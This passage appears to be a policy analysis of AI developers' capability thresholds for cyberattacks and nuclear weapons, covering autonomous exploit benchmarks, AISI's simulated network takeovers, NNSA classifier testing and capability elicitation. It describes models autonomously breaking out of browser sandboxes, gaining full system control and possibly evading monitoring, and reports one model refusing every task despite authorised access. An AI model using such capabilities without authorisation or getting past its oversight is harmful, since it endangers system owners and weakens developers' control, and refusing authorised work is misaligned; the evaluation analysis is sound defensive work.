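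> Models are tested on the harmless stand-in tasks in the annex. A model reaches the upper threshold if teams of recent PhDs using it do as well as specialist-led teams using only tools from 2023, or if specialist-led teams using it finish in less than half the time they need with only the 2023 tools.

The second condition might well apply to Mythos 5. The graders thought that 16 hours of work in the crop exercise would otherwise have taken at least 40 working days, although their estimate is weaker evidence than a comparison with a timed control group. A condition based on speed will also apply to many models valuable for medicine and ordinary biology, so the drafter should pair it with limits on who can use the model for advanced biological work, rather than a ban on releasing it.

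## Setting a threshold for cyberattacks

Developers can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks far more directly than its ability to help with a biological weapon. Any company can have a model attack a copy of a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it takes control. But thresholds for cyberattacks are harder to set. Defenders want the same ability that attackers do, and the software under attack keeps changing, partly because defenders use models to repair it.

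### The same skill for attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system's owner has not allowed, and an exploit is a working way of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Attackers search for zero-days to break into systems, while defenders search for them so that they can be fixed. Defenders often want a working exploit too, because it proves that a flaw is serious and lets them check that the repair holds. A security tester and a criminal may therefore want the same exploit, whereas few biologists need to make anything close to a weapon for their ordinary work. The difference between the tester and the criminal is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and usually the only evidence a model has of that is the user's claim.

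A capability threshold therefore can't separate dangerous models from useful ones, but it can trigger controls on who uses a model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI takes this approach in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which sets up two access tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue provides general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models specialised for authorised attack testing.

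Developers can't easily leave attack skills out of a model either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees these skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that only wants to build a better programming assistant should still expect its model to approach a cyber threshold.

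### The companies' definitions

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Hardened systems have added protections that make them difficult to attack.

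A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

At the High level, OpenAI worries that automation could multiply familiar kinds of attack faster than defenders can respond. At the Critical level, it worries that one person could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. Another concern at High is that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring would weaken the company's control over every other risk. This concern has no parallel in biology, so High cyber capability requires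 protections against misalignment before large-scale use by staff, while High biological capability does not.

Neither cyber level has a fixed baseline like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, so the word "existing" in the High definition is ambiguous. Once several companies' models automate the search for vulnerabilities, someone could argue that a new model doesn't remove a bottleneck because earlier models already have. OpenAI's general criteria for choosing which dangers to track use the tools of 2021 as a baseline, so the better reading is that other AI models don't count toward the baseline here, but OpenAI should specify this in the threshold itself.

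The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one level for cyber misuse. A model reaches it if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. The company's biological level uses the same measure of harm.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no formal cyber threshold that would oblige the company to restrict a model, though it can choose to do so. This matters because Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known mainly for its security, developed an attack that broke out of a browser's isolation, and gained full control of Linux and other systems from an ordinary user's account. Much of this resembles the evidence that later led OpenAI to call a model Critical.

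### AISI's simulated network

The best-known outside test of complete attacks is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

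In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two versions is weak evidence of improvement. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A developer that had tested only the first checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

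Both simulations are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and do not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulation therefore provides evidence about whether a model can automate a complete operation, which is part of the High definition, but little evidence about whether it meets the Critical definition. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, finished the simulation in 7 of 10 attempts. According to its safety report, OpenAI kept the model below Critical because it could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

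### The evidence on Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra met the threshold.

One of its tests was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. The 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives a description of each flaw, the vulnerable source code and the developers' fix. It gets five attempts per vulnerability and earns full marks if any attempt gives it control of the target, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100% even at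 the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

A perfect score under this rule doesn't require perfect reliability. Suppose that a model succeeds in half of its attempts at each vulnerability, and that the attempts are independent:

- Chance of at least one success in five attempts: 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.969
- Chance of succeeding on all 41 vulnerabilities: 0.969^41 ≈ 0.27

Such a model would score 100% more than a quarter of the time, so a score of 100% does not mean that a model never fails. The rule still suits a threat model in which attackers can try repeatedly.

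OpenAI had a different worry, contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different, published one and used it to take control. To reduce the problem, OpenAI assembled 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used far fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process). It also found and used two zero-days. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's skill, although all 20 flaws are in a single piece of software.

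ExploitGym is broader, with 869 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. A model gets no credit for partial progress, and a judge checks that it used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If a commitment had set its threshold at "50% on an exploit test", Astra would have been well above it on ExploitBench but below it on ExploitGym.

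None of these three tests requires a model to find the flaw first. To test that ability, OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and a widely used operating-system kernel. Astra had source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). The experts could intervene only for safety and to validate results, not to offer ideas or steer the research.

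Astra broke into the browser and out of its sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's two accounts differ on the number of flaws used. *Path to Astra* describes several flaws combined into one attack, while the system card describes an exploit that used only one.

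OpenAI also commissioned outside tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table compares Astra with its predecessor on four tests. OpenAI ran the first two, and Irregular ran the others.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
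|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, with four tries each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 targets of kinds used in OpenAI's internal systems, all but one through a zero-day | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Reach 226 security objectives on real products | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out 10 long, multi-stage attack scenarios | 59% average success | 27% average success |

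Irregular's results support a large increase in ability, but they also include the main evidence against the Critical rating. Astra solved none of the seven FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular graded Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, since a model that solved 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). The difficulty grades may not be very reliable either. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, and Astra also did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%).

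### Applying the Critical definition to Astra

OpenAI needed to meet only one of the two Critical conditions. Its explanation of the decision closely follows the first, which concerns zero-days in many hardened systems, so that is the condition to check.

In the definition, "many" refers to systems, so a hundred flaws in one browser would count as only one system. OpenAI reports that, in its expert-led tests, Astra broke into two hardened products. Irregular also reports real zero-days in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device, but it does not present these as successes against fully hardened targets. The browser component was also easier to attack than in normal use because Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox.

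Two successes don't clearly show that a model can break into "many" hardened systems. Even if OpenAI tried only those two products and both attempts succeeded, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 22%, since a model with that rate would succeed twice in a row 5% of the time (0.22^2 ≈ 0.05). But "many" doesn't mean "most", and there are so many hardened systems that a model able to break into a fifth of them would clearly qualify. OpenAI had to judge whether success on two difficult and very different products would carry over to others.

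Counting vulnerabilities instead would have put an earlier model over the threshold. OpenAI rated that model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in one operating-system kernel and others in a mobile operating system and a database, according to The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) also reports that it found two zero-days in V8.

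The best evidence is the browser attack on the official release and the operating-system attack on a hardened configuration. The first browser success should count for less because that copy of the browser lacked some protections. Irregular's result points the other way, but Irregular and OpenAI may not mean the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI's definitions refer to "reasonably hardened" targets at High and "hardened" ones at Critical, while Irregular refers to "fully hardened" ones. No document specifies how the protections differ among the three.

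The amount of effort could also explain the difference. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for a total of 41 hours with dozens of subagents, but Irregular does not state how much time or computing power it allowed for each challenge. OpenAI has withheld the names and configurations of its targets because users may not have installed the fixes. This is prudent, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well protected the products were.

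The phrase **"without human intervention"** has the clearest support. The experts gave Astra a goal and no ideas, and in the operating-system test it needed nothing more. In the browser test, people noticed that the copy was unrepresentative and gave Astra a new target. This was a kind of intervention, but it included no technical help, and an attacker with no expertise could have made the same request. A strict reader might also object that people supplied the source code, which attackers can't get for many critical systems. The SRE-Bench results partly address this objection, because Astra could analyse almost all of the programs without source code.

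The definition's terms "critical" and "all severity levels" also needed judgement. Browsers and operating systems are critical in that almost everyone depends on them, but they are not systems like power grids or payment networks. "All severity levels" could mean that a model must demonstrate exploits at each level, or that the most serious exploits are enough because a model capable of those can presumably manage lesser ones. OpenAI appears to have taken the second view, which seems sensible.

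OpenAI's framework permits these judgements because it bases a determination on both test results and the "totality of available evidence". The evidence makes it hard to defend leaving Astra at High. But on a strict reading of "many", the evidence supports August's precautionary conclusion better than September's firm one. The same discretion would have let a less cautious company keep the lower rating by citing the two targets and Irregular's findings.

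### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI rated this model Critical too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives the model's ExploitGym score as 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the model also found 2,308 potential vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,726 of them. It helped develop working exploits for 948, and CNA reports that 588 of these had been unknown. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 on the same test system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI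 Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

The Linux figures are OpenAI's own, while Mozilla's severity ratings give the Firefox results some outside support. Both sets of results are strong evidence of scale but weaker evidence of autonomy, because researchers were using the model and the reports don't specify how much they guided it. The results also leave open whether the model can find flaws in "many" systems, since the flaws, however numerous, are in only two.

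A test on business software suggests that GPT-6 Cyber's abilities are broad. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that it completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, whose targets include GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. Astra refused every task, even with Daybreak Blue access, so the test can't show how much more capable the specialised model is.

Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, supplied the result closest to critical infrastructure. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber, tested in a mock power plant, found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment. The flaws could expose safety settings. Finding them falls far short of shutting down a plant, but OpenAI's published evidence on Astra had included no comparable industrial test.

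### Whether a fixed threshold lasts

Tests of cyber ability quickly become too easy for new models. Between August and November 2025, OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden token (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using such tests because its models scored too high for the results to be informative.

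AISI has the same problem with its estimates of how long a task models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had capped the number of tokens it could use. A description such as "hardened" stays useful longer than any score, but its meaning changes as software changes.

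Defenders have raised that standard. Brian Grinstead, an engineer on Firefox, told Help Net Security that his team had already used several generations of leading models to harden the browser further before GPT-6 Cyber found new high-severity flaws. A model therefore needs more ability to defeat a "hardened" system in November 2026 than it did when OpenAI wrote the definition in April 2025. If defences continue to improve, a model that once met the Critical threshold could fall below it without losing any ability.

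That would make sense if attackers could do less damage as a result. But a repair protects only those who install it, and many people run old software. Repairs also take time to write. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it had sent 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, with work on others still under way. Three days later, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true". ITPro reported that Google's threat researchers had found that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly. Searching for vulnerabilities can help attackers in the weeks before repairs reach users, even if it helps defenders over a year.

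Restricting one company's model prevents less harm once anyone can download an equally capable one. AISI found that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the leading ones in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, although it did not assume that they would match the more recent jumps as quickly. If they do catch up, a company may have reason to change its safeguards, but the threshold still describes the ability correctly. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards under stated conditions if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, while the definitions of High and Critical stay the same.

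OpenAI also has no level above Critical. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating even though the second is better at most security tasks, and a model that could break into nearly every system in the world would share it too. A drafter could keep the description of the ability, specify how to count targets, and use an older model to separate progress in AI from progress in defence (the figures are invented):

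> After we finish training, an outside security firm chooses ten widely used products, including at least two for critical infrastructure. A model reaches the upper threshold if it takes full control of at least three within 100 hours each. It attacks each product's current release with the maker's recommended protections on, and starts with only a goal and materials any outsider can obtain. Staff may stop a run for safety but may not advise the model. We give the same tasks to one fixed earlier model and publish both scores. A model that reaches the threshold keeps its safeguards until an outside reviewer confirms that most users have installed the security fixes for the products.

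If the earlier model's score falls from one year to the next, the products have probably become harder to attack. If the new model does much better than the earlier one on the same products, the new model is better at attacking them. Choosing the products after training keeps the developer from preparing a model for a known list. The last sentence prevents a company from dropping safeguards when a fix exists but few people have it.

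Under this clause, Astra's two published successes would fall one short of the threshold, even if both products were on the list. OpenAI would have had to test more targets before deciding, or treat the model as over the threshold in the meantime. "Three of ten" is as arbitrary as "many", but the firm that chose the products could tell whether a model had met it.

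## Setting a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons

AI developers rarely publish a measurable nuclear threshold because they can't directly test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They can test a model's hacking ability by having it attack a copy of a real browser. For nuclear weapons, governments keep secret much of the information a tester would need to check the model's answers, and building a bomb takes more than knowledge.

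A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atoms. Building one requires fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This material is very hard to produce, and governments guard it closely. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, for example by using conventional explosives, to contaminate people and places. It requires a radioactive source but no fissile material. Hospitals and industry use such sources, so the material is easier to obtain, but the likely damage is far smaller.

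### OpenAI's reclassification

OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological risk until April 2025, when it moved both into a "research category". OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria: the capability has a plausible route to harm, the company can measure it, the harm would be severe, the harm was not already possible with tools that predate frontier AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

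OpenAI doesn't specify which criteria nuclear risk fails. It says the basics of weapon design are public, but the information and expertise needed to build a working weapon are extensive and classified. It also cites the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment, and legal controls that prevent anyone from fully studying the subject outside a classified setting. The secrecy mainly limits OpenAI's ability to measure the risk, and the physical barriers make the risk less plausible.

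The move considerably weakened OpenAI's commitment. The company promises not to release a model with High capability without sufficient safeguards and to publish capability tests for major releases, but both promises apply only to tracked categories. For research categories, it promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and share summaries "where feasible".

OpenAI does still list a response, which is to heighten safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government. It applies if a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological weapon, or could enable or greatly speed up the undetected development of a nuclear weapon or undetected access to one. This wording doesn't limit who receives the help, so it covers a government's secret programme as well as a terrorist group. But OpenAI labels the response "potential", sets no deadline and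 doesn't mention delaying a release. Separately, it builds safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons and tests how well its models refuse them.

### Anthropic's narrower thresholds

Anthropic had formal nuclear thresholds until February 2026. CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain any of these weapons and deploy them. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it replaced both with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only.

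The narrowing does not appear in the policy's changelog. Anthropic explains it in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month. It argues that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more than that of nuclear and radiological ones, for which the main obstacle is access to materials. Anthropic limits its analysis to chemical and biological weapons "for the time being" but sets no condition for returning to the other two. Its August 2026 Risk Report has the same limit, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on LessWrong.

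Anthropic dropped its promise that a finding about nuclear weapons alone would require stronger protections, but it may not have given up much actual testing. The ASL-3 release safeguards it introduced in 2025 covered all four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic reports that biological weapons were a major initial focus of both the tests and the safeguards. Its usage policy still bans all four.

### What other developers cover

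The table uses METR's comparison from December 2025, except in Anthropic's row.

| Developer | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research category with a "potential" response |
| Anthropic | No threshold since February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of one level covering all four kinds of weapon |
| Microsoft | Part of four levels, from low to critical, covering all four kinds |
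| Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | Named among the risks, together with chemical and biological weapons |
| Meta, G42, Magic, Naver, Cohere | Not named |

A combined level can hide a lack of nuclear testing. Microsoft's framework rates a model High if it meaningfully helps someone with a science degree, for example, to develop and deliver a known weapon of any of the four kinds. Biological evidence alone could justify that rating, so the rating does not show whether anyone tested the model's nuclear knowledge. Google DeepMind's measure, added expected harm, suits nuclear weapons better because it accounts for the difficulty of getting material. But estimating that harm requires much of the information that companies lack.

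The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts some pressure on companies to be more specific. METR notes that the code asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, so a signatory that identifies nuclear weapons as such a risk needs measurable tiers for them. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its scaling policy in separate documents, so the policy may not contain all of the company's nuclear commitments.

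### Testing with classified information

Anthropic has worked around the secrecy by letting the government do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. A pilot programme with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to run until February 2025. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, later told WIRED that the agency had since tested successive models and given the company feedback, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Neither account reports what the testers found.

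The testing also led to a classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic. Anthropic built the classifier from the list, tested it on artificial conversations and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the conversations had been labelled correctly. The two then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Using artificial conversations meant that the NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't have to hand over customers' chats.

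In Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. Since all the errors were missed concerning prompts, the share of concerning prompts, p, follows from the overall error rate of 3.8%:

- 0.052 × p = 0.038, so p ≈ 0.73

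The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were concerning and only about 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the concerning ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81 (0.964^81 ≈ 0.05).

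Even a low rate of false flags matters because real attempts are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics are concerning, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the concerning conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. The company considers the trial a success but has published no error rates for real traffic.

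The partnership became uncertain in early 2026, when the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*). There appears to be no public account of what happened to the nuclear testing afterwards.

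Other developers have access to government testing too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the newest agreements allow tests in classified environments and that companies supply versions with reduced safeguards. Tests for nuclear risks are therefore possible, but the article doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it isn't evidence that any have taken place.

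OpenAI also has some researchers with security clearances. When it made its models available to the US national laboratories in January 2025, it said these researchers would review uses related to nuclear security and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

### Whether to set a threshold at all

The best argument for leaving nuclear weapons without a threshold is that a model cannot supply fissile material. Suppose that a small group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough of it, and that a model raises the group's chance of turning it into a working weapon from 5% to 50% (all figures invented):

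- Without the model: 0.0001 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000
- With the model: 0.0001 × 0.50 = 1 in 20,000

The model makes success ten times as likely, which would exceed most thresholds based on relative uplift, but the group will still almost certainly fail. A developer with limited staff could reasonably address the risk from biological weapons first. The cases selected for Anthropic's September 2026 threat report also include no nuclear ones, although a serious weapons programme might well avoid a commercial chatbot.

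The argument about secrecy partly conflicts with the argument about materials. If missing knowledge is a large part of what stops people from building a bomb, a model that could work out the secret parts would be dangerous, however hard it was to test. If materials are the main obstacle, the secret knowledge and a company's inability to test for it both matter less. OpenAI relies on both arguments, while Anthropic, in its footnote, relies only on the one about materials.

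The argument about materials doesn't apply to governments that already have fissile material or can make it. In the example, a model would raise such a government's chance of success from 5% to 50%. The real increase would be smaller, because the government would probably have its own experts. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold covered help to state programmes, but none of the company's current weapons thresholds replaces the nuclear part.

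Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up a state's weapons work. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the NNSA describes plans to use AI to improve warhead designs and shorten production. He reports that the agency's scientists used generative AI and 3D printing to develop a test vehicle, which measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight, and argues that this takes a fraction of the usual time and money. He is promoting his own agency's programme, and the agency has classified data and decades of experience that a new nuclear state would lack. Still, the NNSA already has fissile material, so other factors limit its work.

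The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, since radioactive sources are easier to obtain than fissile material. In its footnote, Anthropic treats the obstacle as the same for both. OpenAI gives priority to nuclear risk because it expects the harm to be much greater, which is a better reason for putting radiological weapons second. But its definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and contamination of a city centre could be very expensive even if few people died.

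On balance, developers can reasonably omit a public capability threshold for small groups seeking a nuclear bomb. Having no commitment that covers radiological weapons or help to states is harder to justify. The NNSA's work also shows that people with the right clearances can test models for these abilities, even if the public can never see the questions.

### What a company can promise instead

A refusal test is the simplest option. The company asks its released model a fixed set of questions about weapons, mixed with harmless ones about reactors, medicine and policy, and publishes how often the model refuses each kind. Graders record only whether the model tried to help, so they don't need to know whether its answer was correct. But the test measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help, so it doesn't show what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

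A classifier adds protection when the model itself fails to refuse. A company that promises to run one should specify how much traffic it covers, since a classifier that checks a small sample will miss most attempts. The company should also commit to error limits, because it can catch more concerning conversations by blocking more harmless ones.

Only a government test can measure the ability itself. The company can agree on the question beforehand and publish nothing but the answer. A commitment could combine the second and third options (the figures are invented):

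> At least 60 days before we deploy a model, we give a helpful-only version to the government laboratory named in the annex. The laboratory assesses whether the model could give a small group or a government substantial help towards a nuclear or radiological weapon that public sources would not, and answers "yes", "no" or "cannot rule it out". We publish the answer within seven days. If it is "yes" or "cannot rule it out", we do not deploy the model until the laboratory confirms in writing that our safeguards block that help. Our classifier checks every conversation. When tested on prompts that the laboratory writes and we have not seen, it must flag at least 95% of the concerning prompts and no more than 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. If the laboratory cannot or will not test a model, we publish that fact, treat the answer as "cannot rule it out" and have the outside team of security-cleared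 experts named in the annex check the safeguards instead.

Checking the limit on false flags requires a much larger test than Anthropic's. Even if no harmless prompts were flagged, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 of them to be 95% confident that the true rate of false flags was below 1 in 1,000 (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

Readers would have to trust the laboratory, which may want access to the company's models for weapons work. A one-word answer also doesn't show how close a model came to the threshold. But the answer comes from people who can check the physics, and the company cannot soften it. The final sentence covers a dispute like the one in 2026, when a political decision put a company's access to its only qualified testers in doubt.

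## Getting a model to show its full capability

A company can fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold if its tests draw out too little of what the model can do. Under its framework, OpenAI aims for tests that approximate the full capability an attacker in its threat model could extract, so the right amount of effort depends on the attacker. A novice with an ordinary account will get less out of a model than a team with months of time and its own software.

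### Preparing the model

Testers first choose a checkpoint. Ideally they test the version the company will release, but that version may exist only shortly before release. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. An earlier checkpoint leaves more time but may be weaker, as AISI's results for Mythos Preview suggest. Testers can run long studies on an early checkpoint and repeat the shorter tests on the final one.

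Next, testers switch to a helpful-only version, which may have to be a separate model because a model's own training can still make it refuse after the classifiers around it are switched off, as Astra did throughout RemoteExploitBench. Testers should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

Testers then give the model tools and choose its settings. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and divide up its work. OpenAI's framework requires the best scaffolds available and the most capable system settings. Outside testers need these too, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own scaffold when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

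Weak tools usually leave signs in the record of a run, such as repeated error messages or a model that keeps losing track of its files. Testers can check whether the budget of time and computing power is too small by raising it and seeing whether the score improves. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the tester's budget limited the result, and an attacker with a larger budget would do better.

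If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of material), because anyone with the weights can do the same. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, outscored the general version of Astra on ExploitGym. OpenAI's framework makes fine-tuning depend on the access the company expects people to have. But someone who steals the weights has as much access as someone who downloads them, so a company that can't rule out theft has reason to fine-tune its private models too.

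### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that it succeeds in 5% of attempts at a task and that the attempts are independent:

- Chance that all 20 attempts fail: 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36
- Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts: 1 − 0.36 ≈ 0.64

A tester who makes one attempt will probably see a failure, while an attacker who makes 20 will probably succeed.

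A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails 30 times in a row, the highest true success rate, p, that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 30 failures 5% of the time:

- (1 − p)^30 = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

At that rate, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. A company could truthfully report that its model never succeeded in 30 attempts and still release a model that would be useful to a persistent attacker. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate from 10% to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

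The calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. A score of 5% across many tasks could mean that the model solves 5% of the tasks every time and the rest never. In that case, 20 attempts would be no better than one. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had answered correctly before July 2026. Testers therefore need results for each task as well as the average.

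Repetition helps an attacker only if attempts take little time and effort and the attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out at once whether the attack worked. A novice in a laboratory may need weeks to follow one set of instructions and may not be able to tell which of 20 plans is correct. Testers should base the number of attempts on the threat model, with more for cyberattacks than for laboratory work.

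### Reading the transcripts

Testers read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did in each run, to find out why the model failed, because some failures come from a broken tool, a missing file or an unclear instruction. METR calls such failures spurious. In its testing guide, METR warns that testers who wrongly classify genuine failures as spurious will overestimate the model's capability. Testers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, so they should settle the criteria for spurious failures before they see the scores.

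They should also read the transcripts of successful attempts. A model can reach the right answer by an unintended route, without showing the ability being tested, and they can't tell this from the score alone.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

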